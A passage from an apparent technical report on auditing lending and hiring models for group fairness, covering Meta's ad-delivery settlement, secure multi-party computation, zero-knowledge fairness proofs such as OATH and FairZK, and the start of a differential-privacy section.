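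The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among separate campaigns for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did. Balanced delivery therefore does not require the extra cost of the VRS. But to use the simpler method widely, Meta would probably have to sort individual users by estimated race before showing them advertisements, which the VRS avoids.

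According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta extended the VRS to employment and credit advertisements in October 2023. The settlement's targets did not apply to these advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the VRS. This is only one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the VRS did much less where no court-approved target applied.

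Upturn (2025) has since published a plain-language version of this evaluation for legal advocates and enforcement agencies. Neither the evaluation nor Guidehouse's reports measured the effect on housing itself, such as whether more Black families found or applied for homes because of the VRS.

### The end of court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta then became free to change the VRS or switch it off. It is unclear whether Meta has done either.

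Public records of the case become sparse long before that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports. The last covers May to August 2024, and Guidehouse updated it that December. The settlement called for a report every four months, so five more should have followed. The Clearinghouse's November 2025 record of the court docket shows no entries after January 2023, which suggests that by then neither side had asked the judge to end the agreement early or rule on a violation.

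## Computing fairness on encrypted attributes

Meta's auditor had to rely on guesses about race. If people are willing to disclose their group, secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets an auditor use their answers without seeing them. Two organisations each hold one scrambled piece of every answer and calculate the approval gap together. Neither learns any individual's group, and the result is exact for the people who answered.

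### Splitting an answer in two

Suppose a loan applicant records membership of group A as 0 and of group B as 1. The arithmetic is modulo 16, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 15. To share the value 1, the applicant's browser picks a random number from 0 to 15, say 11, and sends it to the regulator. It sends the lender 1 − 11 = −10, which is 6 modulo 16. The numbers 11 and 6 are the applicant's secret shares, and they add up to 17, which is 1 modulo 16.

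Neither share alone reveals anything about the applicant's answer. The regulator's 11 was chosen at random, and the lender was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 15 whether the answer was 0 or 1. Kilbertus and colleagues use a clock with 2⁶⁴ hours so that totals never wrap around.

If both parties know the lender's decisions, they can count group members by addition alone. Here are three approved applicants:

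| Approved applicant | Answer (hidden) | Regulator's share | Lender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Total, modulo 16 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

Each party adds up its own column and announces only the total. The totals, 12 and 6, add up to 18, which is 2 on the clock, so two of the three belong to group B.

For the example lender, the same sum would show that group B made up 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants and received 490 of the 1,130 approvals, which is enough to calculate the 15-point gap in approval rates.

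Totals can still reveal which group a person belongs to. If the parties counted the members of group B among the 1,130 approved applicants and then counted again with one person left out, the difference would show whether that person was in group B. They need to agree on the counts beforehand and refuse any that are very small or cover nearly the same people as another count.

### When the model is secret too

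Addition is enough here because the regulator knows the decisions. If it has only the applicants' data, and the lender wants to keep its model secret, the two parties must also calculate the decisions under encryption. A simple scoring model multiplies each item of data by a weight and adds up the results, so the parties need a way to multiply secret numbers.

They can't just multiply their own shares. If z = z₁ + z₂ and w = w₁ + w₂, then z × w includes z₁ × w₂ and z₂ × w₁, and each of those needs a number from both parties. The usual solution is to prepare a "multiplication triple" in advance. This consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all held as shares so that neither party knows them. The parties then reveal e = z − a and f = w − b, which disclose nothing because a and b are random, and use the identity

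z × w = e × f + f × a + e × b + c

Since e and f are now public, each party can independently calculate its share of the right-hand side. For example, suppose z = 1, w = 3, a = 5 and b = 7. Then c is 35, which is 3 on the 16-hour clock, and e and f are both 12. The right-hand side is 144 + 60 + 84 + 3 = 291, which is also 3 on the clock and matches zw = 1 × 3.

Every multiplication uses up one triple, so a large computation needs many. The parties can make them before any applicant's data arrives. Comparing a score with a cutoff requires a different, slower technique, and division is slower still. However, the parties can check the four-fifths rule without division. Instead of dividing 49% by 64%, they can check whether 5 × 49 is at least 4 × 64. Since 245 is less than 256, the model fails the rule.

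### The 2018 design

Kilbertus and colleagues built a full certification procedure on these operations, with applicants, a provider and a regulator. Applicants split their own answers and send one share to each organisation, which avoids the unsettled question of whether a lender that splits its records has "transmitted" them. For privacy, the procedure requires that only the applicant can read the protected attribute and only the provider can read the model. It also requires that, of the two organisations, only the regulator can read the applicant's other data during certification and only the provider can read it during training.

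The procedure can certify an existing model, train a new one to meet a fairness limit, or check a disputed decision. Kilbertus's thesis sets out the inputs and outputs of each task.

| Task | Provider's input | Regulator's input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The model and its shares of the attribute | Its shares of the attribute and the applicants' other data | The regulator learns whether the model passed and, if so, receives its hash |
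| Fair training | Its shares of the attribute and the applicants' other data | Its shares of the attribute | The provider receives the trained model |
| Decision verification | The model | One applicant's data and decision, and the certified hash | The regulator learns whether the hash and the decision match |

The hash is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. Changing any weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the model from it. The parties calculate the hash inside the encrypted computation. If the provider calculated it alone, it could submit the hash of a different model, and the regulator couldn't calculate it alone without seeing the weights.

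Decision verification is meant to catch a provider that gets one model certified and then uses another. An applicant who doubts a decision sends the regulator the decision and the data it was based on. The provider has to enter a model whose hash matches the certified model's, and the computation checks whether that model gives the same decision.

This catches the provider only if someone whose decision was changed by the switch asks for a check. The example lender rejected 870 applicants. Suppose it secretly switched to a model that rejected another 50, and nine of the 920 rejected applicants, about 1%, asked for a check. The chance that at least one of the nine was among the 50 is about 40%. Anyone the substitute model wrongly approved would have no reason to ask. A match also proves only that the certified model would have made the same decision, which may not reassure the applicant.

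In principle, the applicants could run the computation with the provider themselves, without a regulator. Kilbertus and colleagues rejected this because it would take far more computing power and everyone would have to be online at once. They also offer a version that hides all of the applicants' data from both the regulator and the provider. This version takes about twice as much computing power, and the regulator can no longer check whether the data is correct.

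### Speed and accuracy

Kilbertus and colleagues timed the encrypted computations on a laptop, using five public datasets.

| Dataset | Records used | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 16,384 | 0.80 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 0.83 seconds | 51 minutes |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,096 | 0.29 seconds | 7 minutes |
| German credit | 512 | 0.25 seconds | 1 minute |
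| Police stops | 65,536 | 0.77 seconds | 111 minutes |

These times exclude preparing the triples. The trained models' accuracy stayed within 4% of a conventional method's, although the researchers measured this with an unencrypted program that imitated the encrypted arithmetic. COMPAS was the most difficult dataset. It had seven protected attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data, and under tight fairness limits the model tended to give everyone the same negative prediction, which makes the groups equal but the model useless.

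A more serious problem with the certification times is that the encrypted check calculates the covariance between group membership and the model's score instead of counting approvals. The covariance is quicker to calculate, but a provider could game it. If the model approves everyone with a score above zero, dividing all its weights by 1,000 divides the covariance by 1,000 and leaves every decision unchanged. One of Kilbertus and colleagues' training methods met the fairness limit by shrinking the weights while the groups' approval rates stayed unequal. A regulator should insist on counting approvals, which requires an encrypted comparison for each applicant and would take longer than the published times.

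Since 2018, cryptographers have made the preparation much more efficient. Two parties can now expand short random seeds into the millions of random values they need with little communication, and MPC software can run on graphics processors. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn uses a related form of encrypted computation to test its ranking systems in production. The computation required is therefore no longer a good reason to reject the approach for a simple lending model.

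### What the encryption takes on trust

Secret sharing protects applicants only while the two organisations keep their shares apart, because anyone with both columns of the earlier table could read every answer. If a third organisation also held a share, and all three shares were needed to recover an answer, all three organisations would have to collude. But Kilbertus points out that the encryption does not stop a provider, acting alone, from inferring an applicant's protected attribute from other data, as the proxy methods do.

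The 2018 design also assumes that both organisations are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the procedure but may try to learn what they can from it. That is a strong assumption about a provider that wants to pass. In the simple count, the lender could add 15 to its total before announcing it. Group B would then appear to have 505 approvals and group A 625, raising the four-fifths ratio from 0.77 to 0.81. The regulator would not notice, because every total looks random. Stronger protocols attach a secret check value to each share to expose such changes, or require a zero-knowledge proof that each step was correct. Both methods add overhead, which seems worthwhile for certification.

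Applicants can cheat as well. If a random 5% of each group gave the wrong answer, the 15-point gap would look like 13.5 points. A saboteur could do more damage by sharing the value 500 instead of 1, since neither organisation sees the answer. The organisations can prevent this by calculating z × z − z under encryption for each answer z, because the result is zero only if z is 0 or 1.

No such test exists for the other inputs. In the simple count, the regulator must trust the decisions the lender reports. In the 2018 design, it relies on data from the applicants, who may not know everything the lender used, such as a credit score it bought from another company. The model could then pass the fairness check on different data from what it uses to make real decisions.

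### Certifying with the regulator's own data

In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020) assume that the provider will try anything to get an unfair model certified. In their design, the regulator runs the secret model under encryption on its own test set, which includes each person's group. If the model passes, the regulator signs its hash. Every later prediction also runs under encryption, and the client's software rejects the result unless the regulator has signed the model's hash. A provider that switched models would be caught at the next prediction, without anyone having to complain.

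This method solves a different problem from the 2018 design. It hides the model from the regulator and the client's data from the provider, but the regulator must already know the group of everyone in its test set. To test the example lender, the regulator would have to recruit people who resemble the lender's applicants and are willing to state their group.

Segal and colleagues also calculate how much data the regulator needs, which Kilbertus and colleagues do not. Each group must have at least this many people:

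2 ÷ (limit − measured gap)² × ln(2 × number of groups × number of possible decisions ÷ δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance of certifying a model that exceeds the limit. With a limit of 20 points, a measured gap of 15 points and a δ of 5%, the lender would need about 4,060 people from each group. This requirement is very cautious, since with 1,000 people from each group the usual 95% interval ends at 19.3 points, inside the limit.

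In their tests, this caution made certificates hard to get. They trained six models in the ordinary way and set a limit of 5 points on the approval gap. Only one passed, a model that classified coloured handwritten digits. Another, which predicted sex from photographs of faces, had a gap of 0.7 points between Black and White people but failed because the test set was too small.

A regulator short of data might reuse a public test set, but the provider could then train a model to behave well on those examples and badly on everyone else. Segal and colleagues suggest altering the examples at random after the provider has fixed its model. In a test on face photographs, they rotated and cropped the images, blanked out some pixels and added noise. When they built a model that tried to recognise the altered photographs and treat them fairly, it could match the fair model's fairness gap only if its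 accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. It is hard to see how this would work for loans, because altering an applicant's income can change the right decision.

The experiments tested the statistics but not the encryption. Segal and colleagues estimate that checking the hash would add about 25% overhead to an encrypted prediction. They say the scheme makes sense only if predictions already run under encryption. An ordinary lender reads its applicants' data, so it would have to change how it makes every decision to use the scheme.

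### Whether people would take part

The 2018 design depends on applicants supplying their protected attributes. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed 795 responses. The researchers recruited an additional 300 non-white participants because the first batches were mostly white. Participants first saw an illustrated explanation of biased hiring systems and MPC, and had to answer three questions about it correctly before continuing.

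Each participant then made five choices between two ways of running a fairness check, with the option of rejecting both. The two differed in seven features, including payment, the type of data collected and who stored it. Afterwards, participants ranked the features directly. The table shows the weight of four features as a share of the total for all seven.

| Feature | In direct ranking | In the choices |
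|---|---|---|
| How the data is protected | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| What data is collected | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| What kind of fairness the check serves | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |

Participants ranked payment near the bottom, yet it affected their choices more than anything else. When they rated each option separately, average acceptance was 40% without payment, 59% for a $1 gift card and 80% for a $5 one.

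Acceptance rose from 76% when the data was anonymised and encrypted to 86% when MPC also split it so that nobody held all of it. Participants preferred regulators and auditing agencies (74%) to the companies that develop hiring systems (64%) for running the check. They preferred research centres (77%) to commercial companies (57%) for storing the data. The government was also an option, but He and colleagues give no acceptance score for it. In the 2018 design, however, a regulator would hold half of the shares.

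He and colleagues also describe a procedure in which a trusted third party receives each candidate's answer, splits it and keeps one share. Splitting the answer in the candidate's own browser is safer, because the third party could otherwise read every answer as it arrived.

These ratings measure stated willingness, not participation, since nobody in the survey handed over their ethnicity for a real audit. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. The payment result may therefore be too strong, and the survey may overstate willingness in general. By contrast, LinkedIn invites members to state their race or ethnicity voluntarily, without MPC, and about 6% of its US members have done so.

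### How missing answers distort the gap

These four versions of the lender example show that the measured gap depends on whether the people who answer differ from those who don't, so a low response rate isn't necessarily a problem.

| Who answers | Group A's measured approval rate | Group B's measured approval rate | Measured gap | Four-fifths ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 49% | 15 points | 0.77 |
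| 60% of group A and 30% of group B | 64% | 49% | 15 points | 0.77 |
| 60% of approved applicants and 20% of rejected ones | 84% | 74% | 10 points | 0.88 |
| The same, but 40% of group A's rejected applicants | 73% | 74% | 1.5 points in B's favour | 0.98 |

If members of one group are less willing to answer regardless of the decision they received, the only harm is a wider margin of error. But a model that should fail can pass if rejected applicants are less willing to answer than accepted ones, even when their reluctance has nothing to do with their group.

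An auditor can correct for reluctance to answer that depends only on the decision, as in the third row, because it does not change group A's share of the approved or the rejected applicants who answer. As with quantification, the auditor can combine those shares with the lender's own totals to get the 15-point gap. The same correction fails for the last row, where it gives a gap of about 2 points in B's favour. The auditor could not tell from the answers which situation it was in.

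LinkedIn had a similar difficulty. Before it adopted its current method, it tried to correct statistically for differences between members who volunteer their race and those who don't. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected figures showed the right direction of bias, but that its size was hard to estimate accurately. A certificate with a numerical threshold needs an accurate estimate of the size.

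The survey only partly shows who would be missing. Non-white participants accepted a check with only basic protection more often than white participants did (80% versus 74%), which is encouraging for groups that audits often lack data on. Payment appealed more to men and to people under 45, so it could enlarge the sample but also skew it. But He and colleagues surveyed people who were still looking for work, not people an employer had just rejected. A regulator could reduce any effect of rejection on who answers by collecting answers with the application, before anyone knows the decision, provided that applicants believe the lender can't read them.

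### Uses so far

In the best-known use of MPC for group statistics, the Boston Women's Workforce Council measures wage gaps by sex and race across local employers. Each employer submits encrypted pay data, and the Council learns only the combined figures. This is good evidence that ordinary organisations can use MPC. But the employers already know their employees' sex and race, and MPC is used to hide what each company pays. The result also describes the city's employers as a whole, so no single employer can fail, and each has much less reason to enter false figures than a lender seeking a certificate.

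LinkedIn's system is closer to a fairness audit. It matters for hiring because the company uses AI to recommend jobs and help recruiters search for candidates. One team holds estimates of members' race, based mostly on surname and location, and another holds the ranking system's scores and outcomes. The teams match their records using doubly encrypted member IDs. The first team then multiplies the second team's encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds up the products, without being able to read any of the encrypted values. The second team decrypts only the totals.

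*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), an earlier description of the system, explains that neither team learns a member's identity, race estimate and test data together. The report's demonstrations left out the encrypted arithmetic, but by 2026 LinkedIn had run the full process on two ranking systems. Each measurement also requires legal approval and a minimum number of people, which makes it harder to single anyone out by comparing results.

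Both teams work for LinkedIn, so only company rules stop them from pooling their data, and no outside regulator takes part. Having an independent body take over the first team's role would make the separation more credible, but the result would still be affected by errors in estimating race from names and places.

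## Proving fairness while keeping the model secret

A provider that holds group labels, as many employers do, can calculate its own approval gap, but the auditor needs a reason to believe the figure. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince the auditor that the figure is correct without revealing its model or its records.

This does not help where nobody collected the attribute. In most of the systems below, the provider can read the group labels but the auditor cannot, unlike with secure multi-party computation (MPC). The example lender therefore needs labels before it can use these systems. Suppose its 2,000 applicants have now told it which group they belong to.

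### Sealing the model and the records

The lender must first fix the model and records that the proof covers. To do this, it calculates a short string, called a commitment, from a file and a secret random number, and gives the string to the auditor. A commitment is hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning the lender cannot later find a different file that fits the same string.

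The random number keeps the group label hidden. The label can only be 0 or 1, so if the lender sent a hash of the label alone, the auditor could hash both values and see which one matched.

In their OATH system, Franzese and colleagues also use a kind of commitment that allows arithmetic. For each secret value x, the lender holds x and a tag. The auditor holds a key for that value and a number Δ, which is the same for all of them:

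tag = key + Δ × x

A short protocol gives each side its own numbers without revealing the other side's. In this example, Δ is 23, numbers wrap around to 0 after 100, and the secret value is 1 for members of group B.

| Approved applicant | Value (hidden) | Auditor's key | Lender's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 40 | 63 |
| Second | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Third | 1 | 15 | 38 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 2 | 25 | 71 |

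The lender announces that two of the three belong to group B and sends the total of its tags, 71. The auditor calculates 25 + 23 × 2, gets 71 and accepts. To claim three members of B, the lender would need to send 94, which it cannot work out without knowing Δ. A guess would succeed about once in 101 tries in this example, but real systems use numbers so large that a guess would almost never succeed.

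### What the lender proves

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the lender follows the procedure, the auditor accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a lender that cheats has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor.
- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true. In the example above, an auditor who knew that the answer was 2 could have calculated 71 without the lender's help, so receiving the tags told it nothing more about who belongs to B.

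The lender's statement is that it knows a model M, an audit set D and random numbers r and s for which all of the following hold:

- commit(M, r) and commit(D, s) equal the two strings the auditor already has
- each decision in the count is the one M gives for that record in D
- |approved in A ÷ members of A − approved in B ÷ members of B| ≤ t

The auditor sees the two strings and the limit t. It usually also learns the model's general design, such as the number of layers, and in OATH it learns the size of each group.

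In OATH, the lender goes through the audit set one record at a time. For each record, it proves that the sealed model gives the decision it reports, then updates hidden counts of members and approvals in each group. It can then compare the groups' approval rates without division. If it approved 640 of 1,000 people in one group and 490 of 1,000 in the other, and the limit is 20 percentage points, it has to show that 640 × 1,000 − 490 × 1,000, which is 150,000, is no more than 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000, which is 200,000. One way to do this is to prove that 200,000 − 150,000, which is 50,000, is in a public list of non-negative numbers, without revealing its position. With a limit of 10 points, the difference would be −50,000, which is not in the list, so the lender could not complete the proof.

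Almost all the computation goes into proving the decisions, but for small models this is now practical. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) timed this direct approach in *FairZK*, using a laptop and the 45,222 records of the Adult dataset. It took 5.4 seconds for a logistic regression, the traditional type of credit-scoring model, and 40 seconds for a small neural network. With 1,000 German loan applicants, both took less than a second. The proofs were large, at 87 to 614 megabytes, but the example lender could clearly prove its whole statement this way. More elaborate systems are useful mainly for large models and for checks that continue once a model is in use.

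The proof covers only the records that the lender sealed, even if they are false. If the lender relabelled 45 of group B's rejected applicants as members of A, the approval rates would become 61.2% and 51.3%. The lender could then prove that the gap was under 10 points, and the auditor would find nothing wrong with the proof. The auditor could supply the audit set itself, but Franzese and colleagues point out that collecting one is expensive and gives a dishonest auditor a way to rig the result.

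### Who can check the proof

Only the auditor who holds the keys can rely on the tags in the earlier example. That auditor knows Δ and could invent matching tags for any total, so everyone else has to trust the auditor. Other systems produce a proof that anyone can check without contacting the provider. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* describes such a system for decision trees.

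In Europe, a lender that uses ethnicity data to test for bias must eventually delete that data. If the proof is a public file, a regulator could still check it after the deletion, but could not ask a new question about the same applicants.

Zero-knowledge proofs also seem to fit better than secret shares with the European rule against letting "other parties" access the data, because the auditors could not recover anyone's ethnicity even by combining everything they receive.

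### Proofs about training

A provider can also prove that it trained the model under a fairness constraint. *Confidential-PROFITT* does this for decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of questions, such as whether they live in district X. The training method limits how much the answer to each question reveals about the protected attribute. The provider then proves to an auditor that it kept to this limit, without disclosing the tree or the training data.

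Statisticians call the amount revealed "information gain" and often measure it in bits. In the lender example, the groups are the same size, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which group an applicant belongs to. Learning the applicant's district removes 0.19 bits. Under a limit of 0.1 bits, the tree's first split could not use the district.

In tests on four datasets, the proof took less than two minutes. The limit also made the finished trees fairer, as measured by either the approval gap or equalised odds. But limiting each question does not set a limit on the approval gap, so a regulator with a threshold of 10 points could not tell from the limit whether the tree complied. Franzese and colleagues add that a dishonest provider could construct an easy dataset on which the model looks fair.

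*ZKBoost* (2026) applies proofs of training to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. It also includes a procedure for random forests, another such method, that checks where each training record ends up in each tree and whether the tree's questions and predictions follow from the data. Such a proof shows that the provider trained the model as it said, which is not in itself evidence of fairness. It would be useful alongside a proof of the approval gap, for example if a regulator had approved a training method and wanted to confirm that the lender had used it.

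### Proofs for a single applicant

FairProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, proves the individual-fairness certificate described earlier. The certificate gives each applicant a distance ε within which the model's decision stays the same. If the model doesn't use group membership, the lender needs no group labels for this.

FairProof works on neural networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides all possible applicants into flat-sided regions and scores everyone in a region with the same linear formula. To find ε, the provider starts in the applicant's region and searches outward, checking the nearest sides first, until it reaches a side where the decision changes. It repeats the search for every possible value of the protected attribute and reports the shortest distance.

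Yadav and colleagues reduce the work by proving facts only about the regions the search visited. They also measure the distance to the infinite plane containing a region's side, which is easier to prove than the distance to the side itself. The plane can't be farther away than the side, so the reported ε may be too low but not too high.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. For the German loan data, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was only 43.5 kilobytes. They accept that the method may be impractical for very large models, and suggest that providers could verify only the final layers.

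*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with a calculation of bounds. For a range of possible inputs, the system works out, layer by layer, the highest and lowest value each neuron could have. Many networks pass these values through a curved function, so the system uses two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it. The provider finds the lines by ordinary computation and then proves only that the curve lies between them. This requires checking each line at no more than four points: the two ends of the range and up to two places where the curve has the same slope as the line.

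The proving time no longer grows exponentially. For networks with 2.9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), a proof took four to six minutes to produce and 10 to 14 seconds to check. On the only publicly available FairProof test, the system took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof, but FairProof's proof was smaller and quicker to check.

The largest networks recognised handwritten digits, and the proofs showed that small changes to an image would not change the answer. The result should carry over to individual fairness, because Yadav and colleagues showed that a provider can prove it by repeating this kind of proof for each value of the protected attribute. With four racial categories, that would take about four times as long. The timed software left out the zero-knowledge property for simplicity, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that including it would multiply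 the proving time by a small constant.

A failed proof does not show that a model is unfair, because the bounds are approximate and can miss a guarantee that holds. A successful proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers. Rounding changed the results by less than 0.3% for most of the ReLU networks, but by 12.6% for the FairProof network, where the researchers used coarser rounding. They found no case where rounding changed the verdict, but they don't prove that it never could. Azkaban, another system from 2026, guarantees that rounding won't change the verdict, though Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and produces much larger proofs.

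### Spot checks on real decisions

If every applicant receives a proof about the same sealed model, the lender cannot quietly use a different one. But applicants have to wait for their proofs. Franzese and colleagues put the client-facing time for FairProof at about four minutes per application, for a network with 130 parameters. OATH takes 0.23 seconds with a network of the same size, because the applicant doesn't receive a proof. It works as follows:

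1. The applicant sends the lender a signed application, which includes their group.
2. The lender replies with a signed decision.
3. The applicant's software sends the auditor a commitment to the application and decision.
4. Later, the lender seals all its records and proves that the approval gap across them is within the limit.
5. The auditor picks records at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the certified model gives the recorded decision and that the record matches the applicant's commitment.

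If a record and a commitment don't match, the signatures show who is lying. The auditor samples each group separately because a few false records can greatly change a small group's approval rate. Changing five decisions in a group of 50 can move its rate by 10 percentage points, yet a sample from all 10,000 applicants could easily miss all five.

If the lender has distorted the gap by an amount d and the auditor checks n records in each group, then

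chance of catching the lender ≥ 1 − (1 − d ÷ 2)ⁿ

Suppose the example lender wants its 15-point gap to look like 10 points. With 100 checks in each group, the formula guarantees at least a 92% chance of catching the lender. The real chance is above 99%, because the lender would have to falsify 50 decisions. The auditor would also catch a lender that relabelled applicants, since each applicant's commitment contains the group they gave. Franzese and colleagues use 3,800 checks per group, so even a one-point distortion has about a five in a billion chance of going unnoticed.

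The audit saves work because the number of checks does not depend on the number of applicants. If the lender makes a million decisions, it proves 7,600 of them correct, and the rest only need to be counted, which takes little computation. For a logistic regression, the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop, or 0.005 seconds per decision for a million decisions. Most of that time was spent matching records to applicants' commitments.

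For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate that a million decisions would require 9.7 seconds of offline work each, compared with 535 seconds each if every decision were proved directly. The offline work would total 112 days of computing, more than half of it for an initial test on 10,358 records before the model goes into use. A lender with only 10,000 applicants would need nearly the same total, about 16 minutes per decision, so proving every decision directly would be faster.

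The later version of OATH, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), focuses on decisions made in real use. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes this version as having only the recording and audit phases. Dropping the initial test would avoid much of the computation for a large model, but the regulator would have no evidence until the model had already affected people.

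### What OATH takes for granted

OATH assumes that the provider cannot make up applicants. If the example lender could add 109 fake members of group B and approve them all, B's approval rate would rise to 54% and the gap would fall to 10 points. Every spot check would succeed, because the lender would also have sent the auditor matching commitments. Somebody therefore has to verify applicants' identities. OATH also assumes that the provider, the auditor and the applicants do not collude, and that applicants tell the truth.

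Applicants also have to reveal their group to the lender, which American credit law generally rules out for race outside mortgages.

The 2024 version also makes a model pass by giving each group its own cutoff score. A lender could then meet the limit on the gap by committing direct discrimination. The proof works just as well with one cutoff for everyone, and a regulator could require the lender to prove that it used only one.

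Rathi and colleagues add a check that could expose direct discrimination. The provider runs each application twice, changing only the protected attribute, and proves that the decision stays the same. The example lender would pass, since its model ignores group membership. A second check tests whether similar applicants received the same decision, which requires comparing every pair. The number of comparisons grows quickly, reaching almost two million for 2,000 applicants. If either check fails, the auditor learns that at least one pair received different decisions but can't tell which people were involved.

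### Proofs from group averages

FairZK, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, avoids running the model on individual records. The provider proves a fairness score that it calculates from the model's weights and two statistics for each input. One is the difference between the groups' averages, and the other is the farthest anyone is from the average for their own group. For a logistic regression, the formula is:

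score = ¼ × |sum of (weight × difference in averages)| + ½ × sum of (|weight| × farthest distance)

The score is an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average predictions. Suppose the example lender uses a logistic regression whose only input is the district, which is 1 for X and 0 for Y. The groups' average inputs are 0.8 and 0.3, a difference of 0.5. The farthest any applicant is from their group's average is 0.8, for a member of A who lives in Y. If the model predicts 70% for X and 40% for Y, its weight is about 1.25. The score is then 0.16 + 0.50, or 0.66, so the lender has proved that the difference is at most 66 percentage points, when it is actually 15. The 0.16 is close to the actual difference, but the 0.50 allows for every applicant being as far from their group's average as the most extreme one.

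Real models have more inputs and layers, which makes the limit looser. Every score that Zhang and colleagues report is above 1, although a difference in approval rates cannot exceed 1, or 100 percentage points. One network for German loans had a gap of 1.4 points and a score of 301, while a network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data had a gap of 24.9 points and a score of 173. Zhang and colleagues accept that the limits are loose and use the score to compare models with the same design and statistics. In their tests, it ranked such models in the right order. A regulator could use it to compare two versions of a lender's model, but not to decide whether either meets a threshold.

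Even with a tighter formula, the score would still be based on average predictions, while a lender usually approves everyone above a cutoff. If the model's prediction were 0.51 for every member of A and 0.49 for every member of B, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a cutoff of 0.5 would approve all of A and none of B.

In return, FairZK is fast. On a single processor core of a laptop, it took 3 milliseconds for a logistic regression and 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. Part of this speed comes from checking answers instead of calculating them inside the proof. For example, to prove which number in a hidden list is the largest, the provider picks one and shows that it is in the list and that no other number exceeds it. Zhang and colleagues use a more complicated version of this idea for the slowest step, which measures how much each layer can magnify differences.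 For the largest layers they tested, their version was 1,045 times faster than an estimate for the standard method.

FairZK needs only group-level statistics, so it could also help a lender that has no group labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking these statistics from the census, or from a third party that proves it calculated them correctly from its own sealed data. But a lender's applicants may not resemble the general population, and the census doesn't cover inputs such as repayment history.

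### What larger models would cost

The table compares the five systems. The researchers used different computers, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| System | What the provider proves | Data it covers | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential-PROFITT* | Each question in a tree reveals little about the protected attribute | Training data | Decision trees and groups of trees | Under 2 minutes per tree |
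| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | People similar to the applicant would get the same decision | One applicant | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per applicant, plus 80 seconds offline |
| The system of Zhong and colleagues | Small changes to an input would not change the answer | One input | 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes per input |
| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | The approval gap is within the limit | A test set and all recorded decisions | 130 parameters (42.5 million estimated) | 0.23 seconds per applicant, plus 97 minutes offline per million applicants (112 days estimated) |
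| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | The model has a particular fairness score | Group averages and extremes | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds per model |

FairZK's time for its largest model looks far shorter than OATH's, but only OATH proves the approval gap itself. No system in the table has proved that gap in a full test for a model with millions of parameters.

The estimate for OATH may now be too pessimistic, because it relies on a 2021 method for proving a network's decisions. Zhang and colleagues used newer techniques to prove 7,600 decisions by a small network in a single combined proof, which took 5.8 seconds. That time excludes the slow step of matching records to applicants' commitments, so it does not cover a full OATH audit.

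Large language models are much bigger. Zhang and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one output from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the decisions for the example lender's 2,000 applicants would take about three weeks, and 7,600 spot checks would take 79 days. A company could shorten this by proving different decisions on different machines, so the obstacle is the expense. The cost also rises with the length of the text, which matters for a hiring model that reads whole CVs.

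Zhong and colleagues cite DeepProve, a 2026 system that produces proofs for language models and also covers a model's complete output. However, many lenders and employers rent their language models and do not have the weights, so the developer would have to seal the model and produce the proofs, and would need the applicants' records.

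## Adding random noise to protect group membership

Encryption and zero-knowledge proofs hide the records behind a result, but comparing two exact totals can still reveal one person's group. If the lender adds random noise to both totals, nobody can be sure whether they differ because of that person or because of the noise. Applicants can also add noise themselves when they first state their group. Noise reduces accuracy, and how much depends heavily on who adds the noise.

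### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

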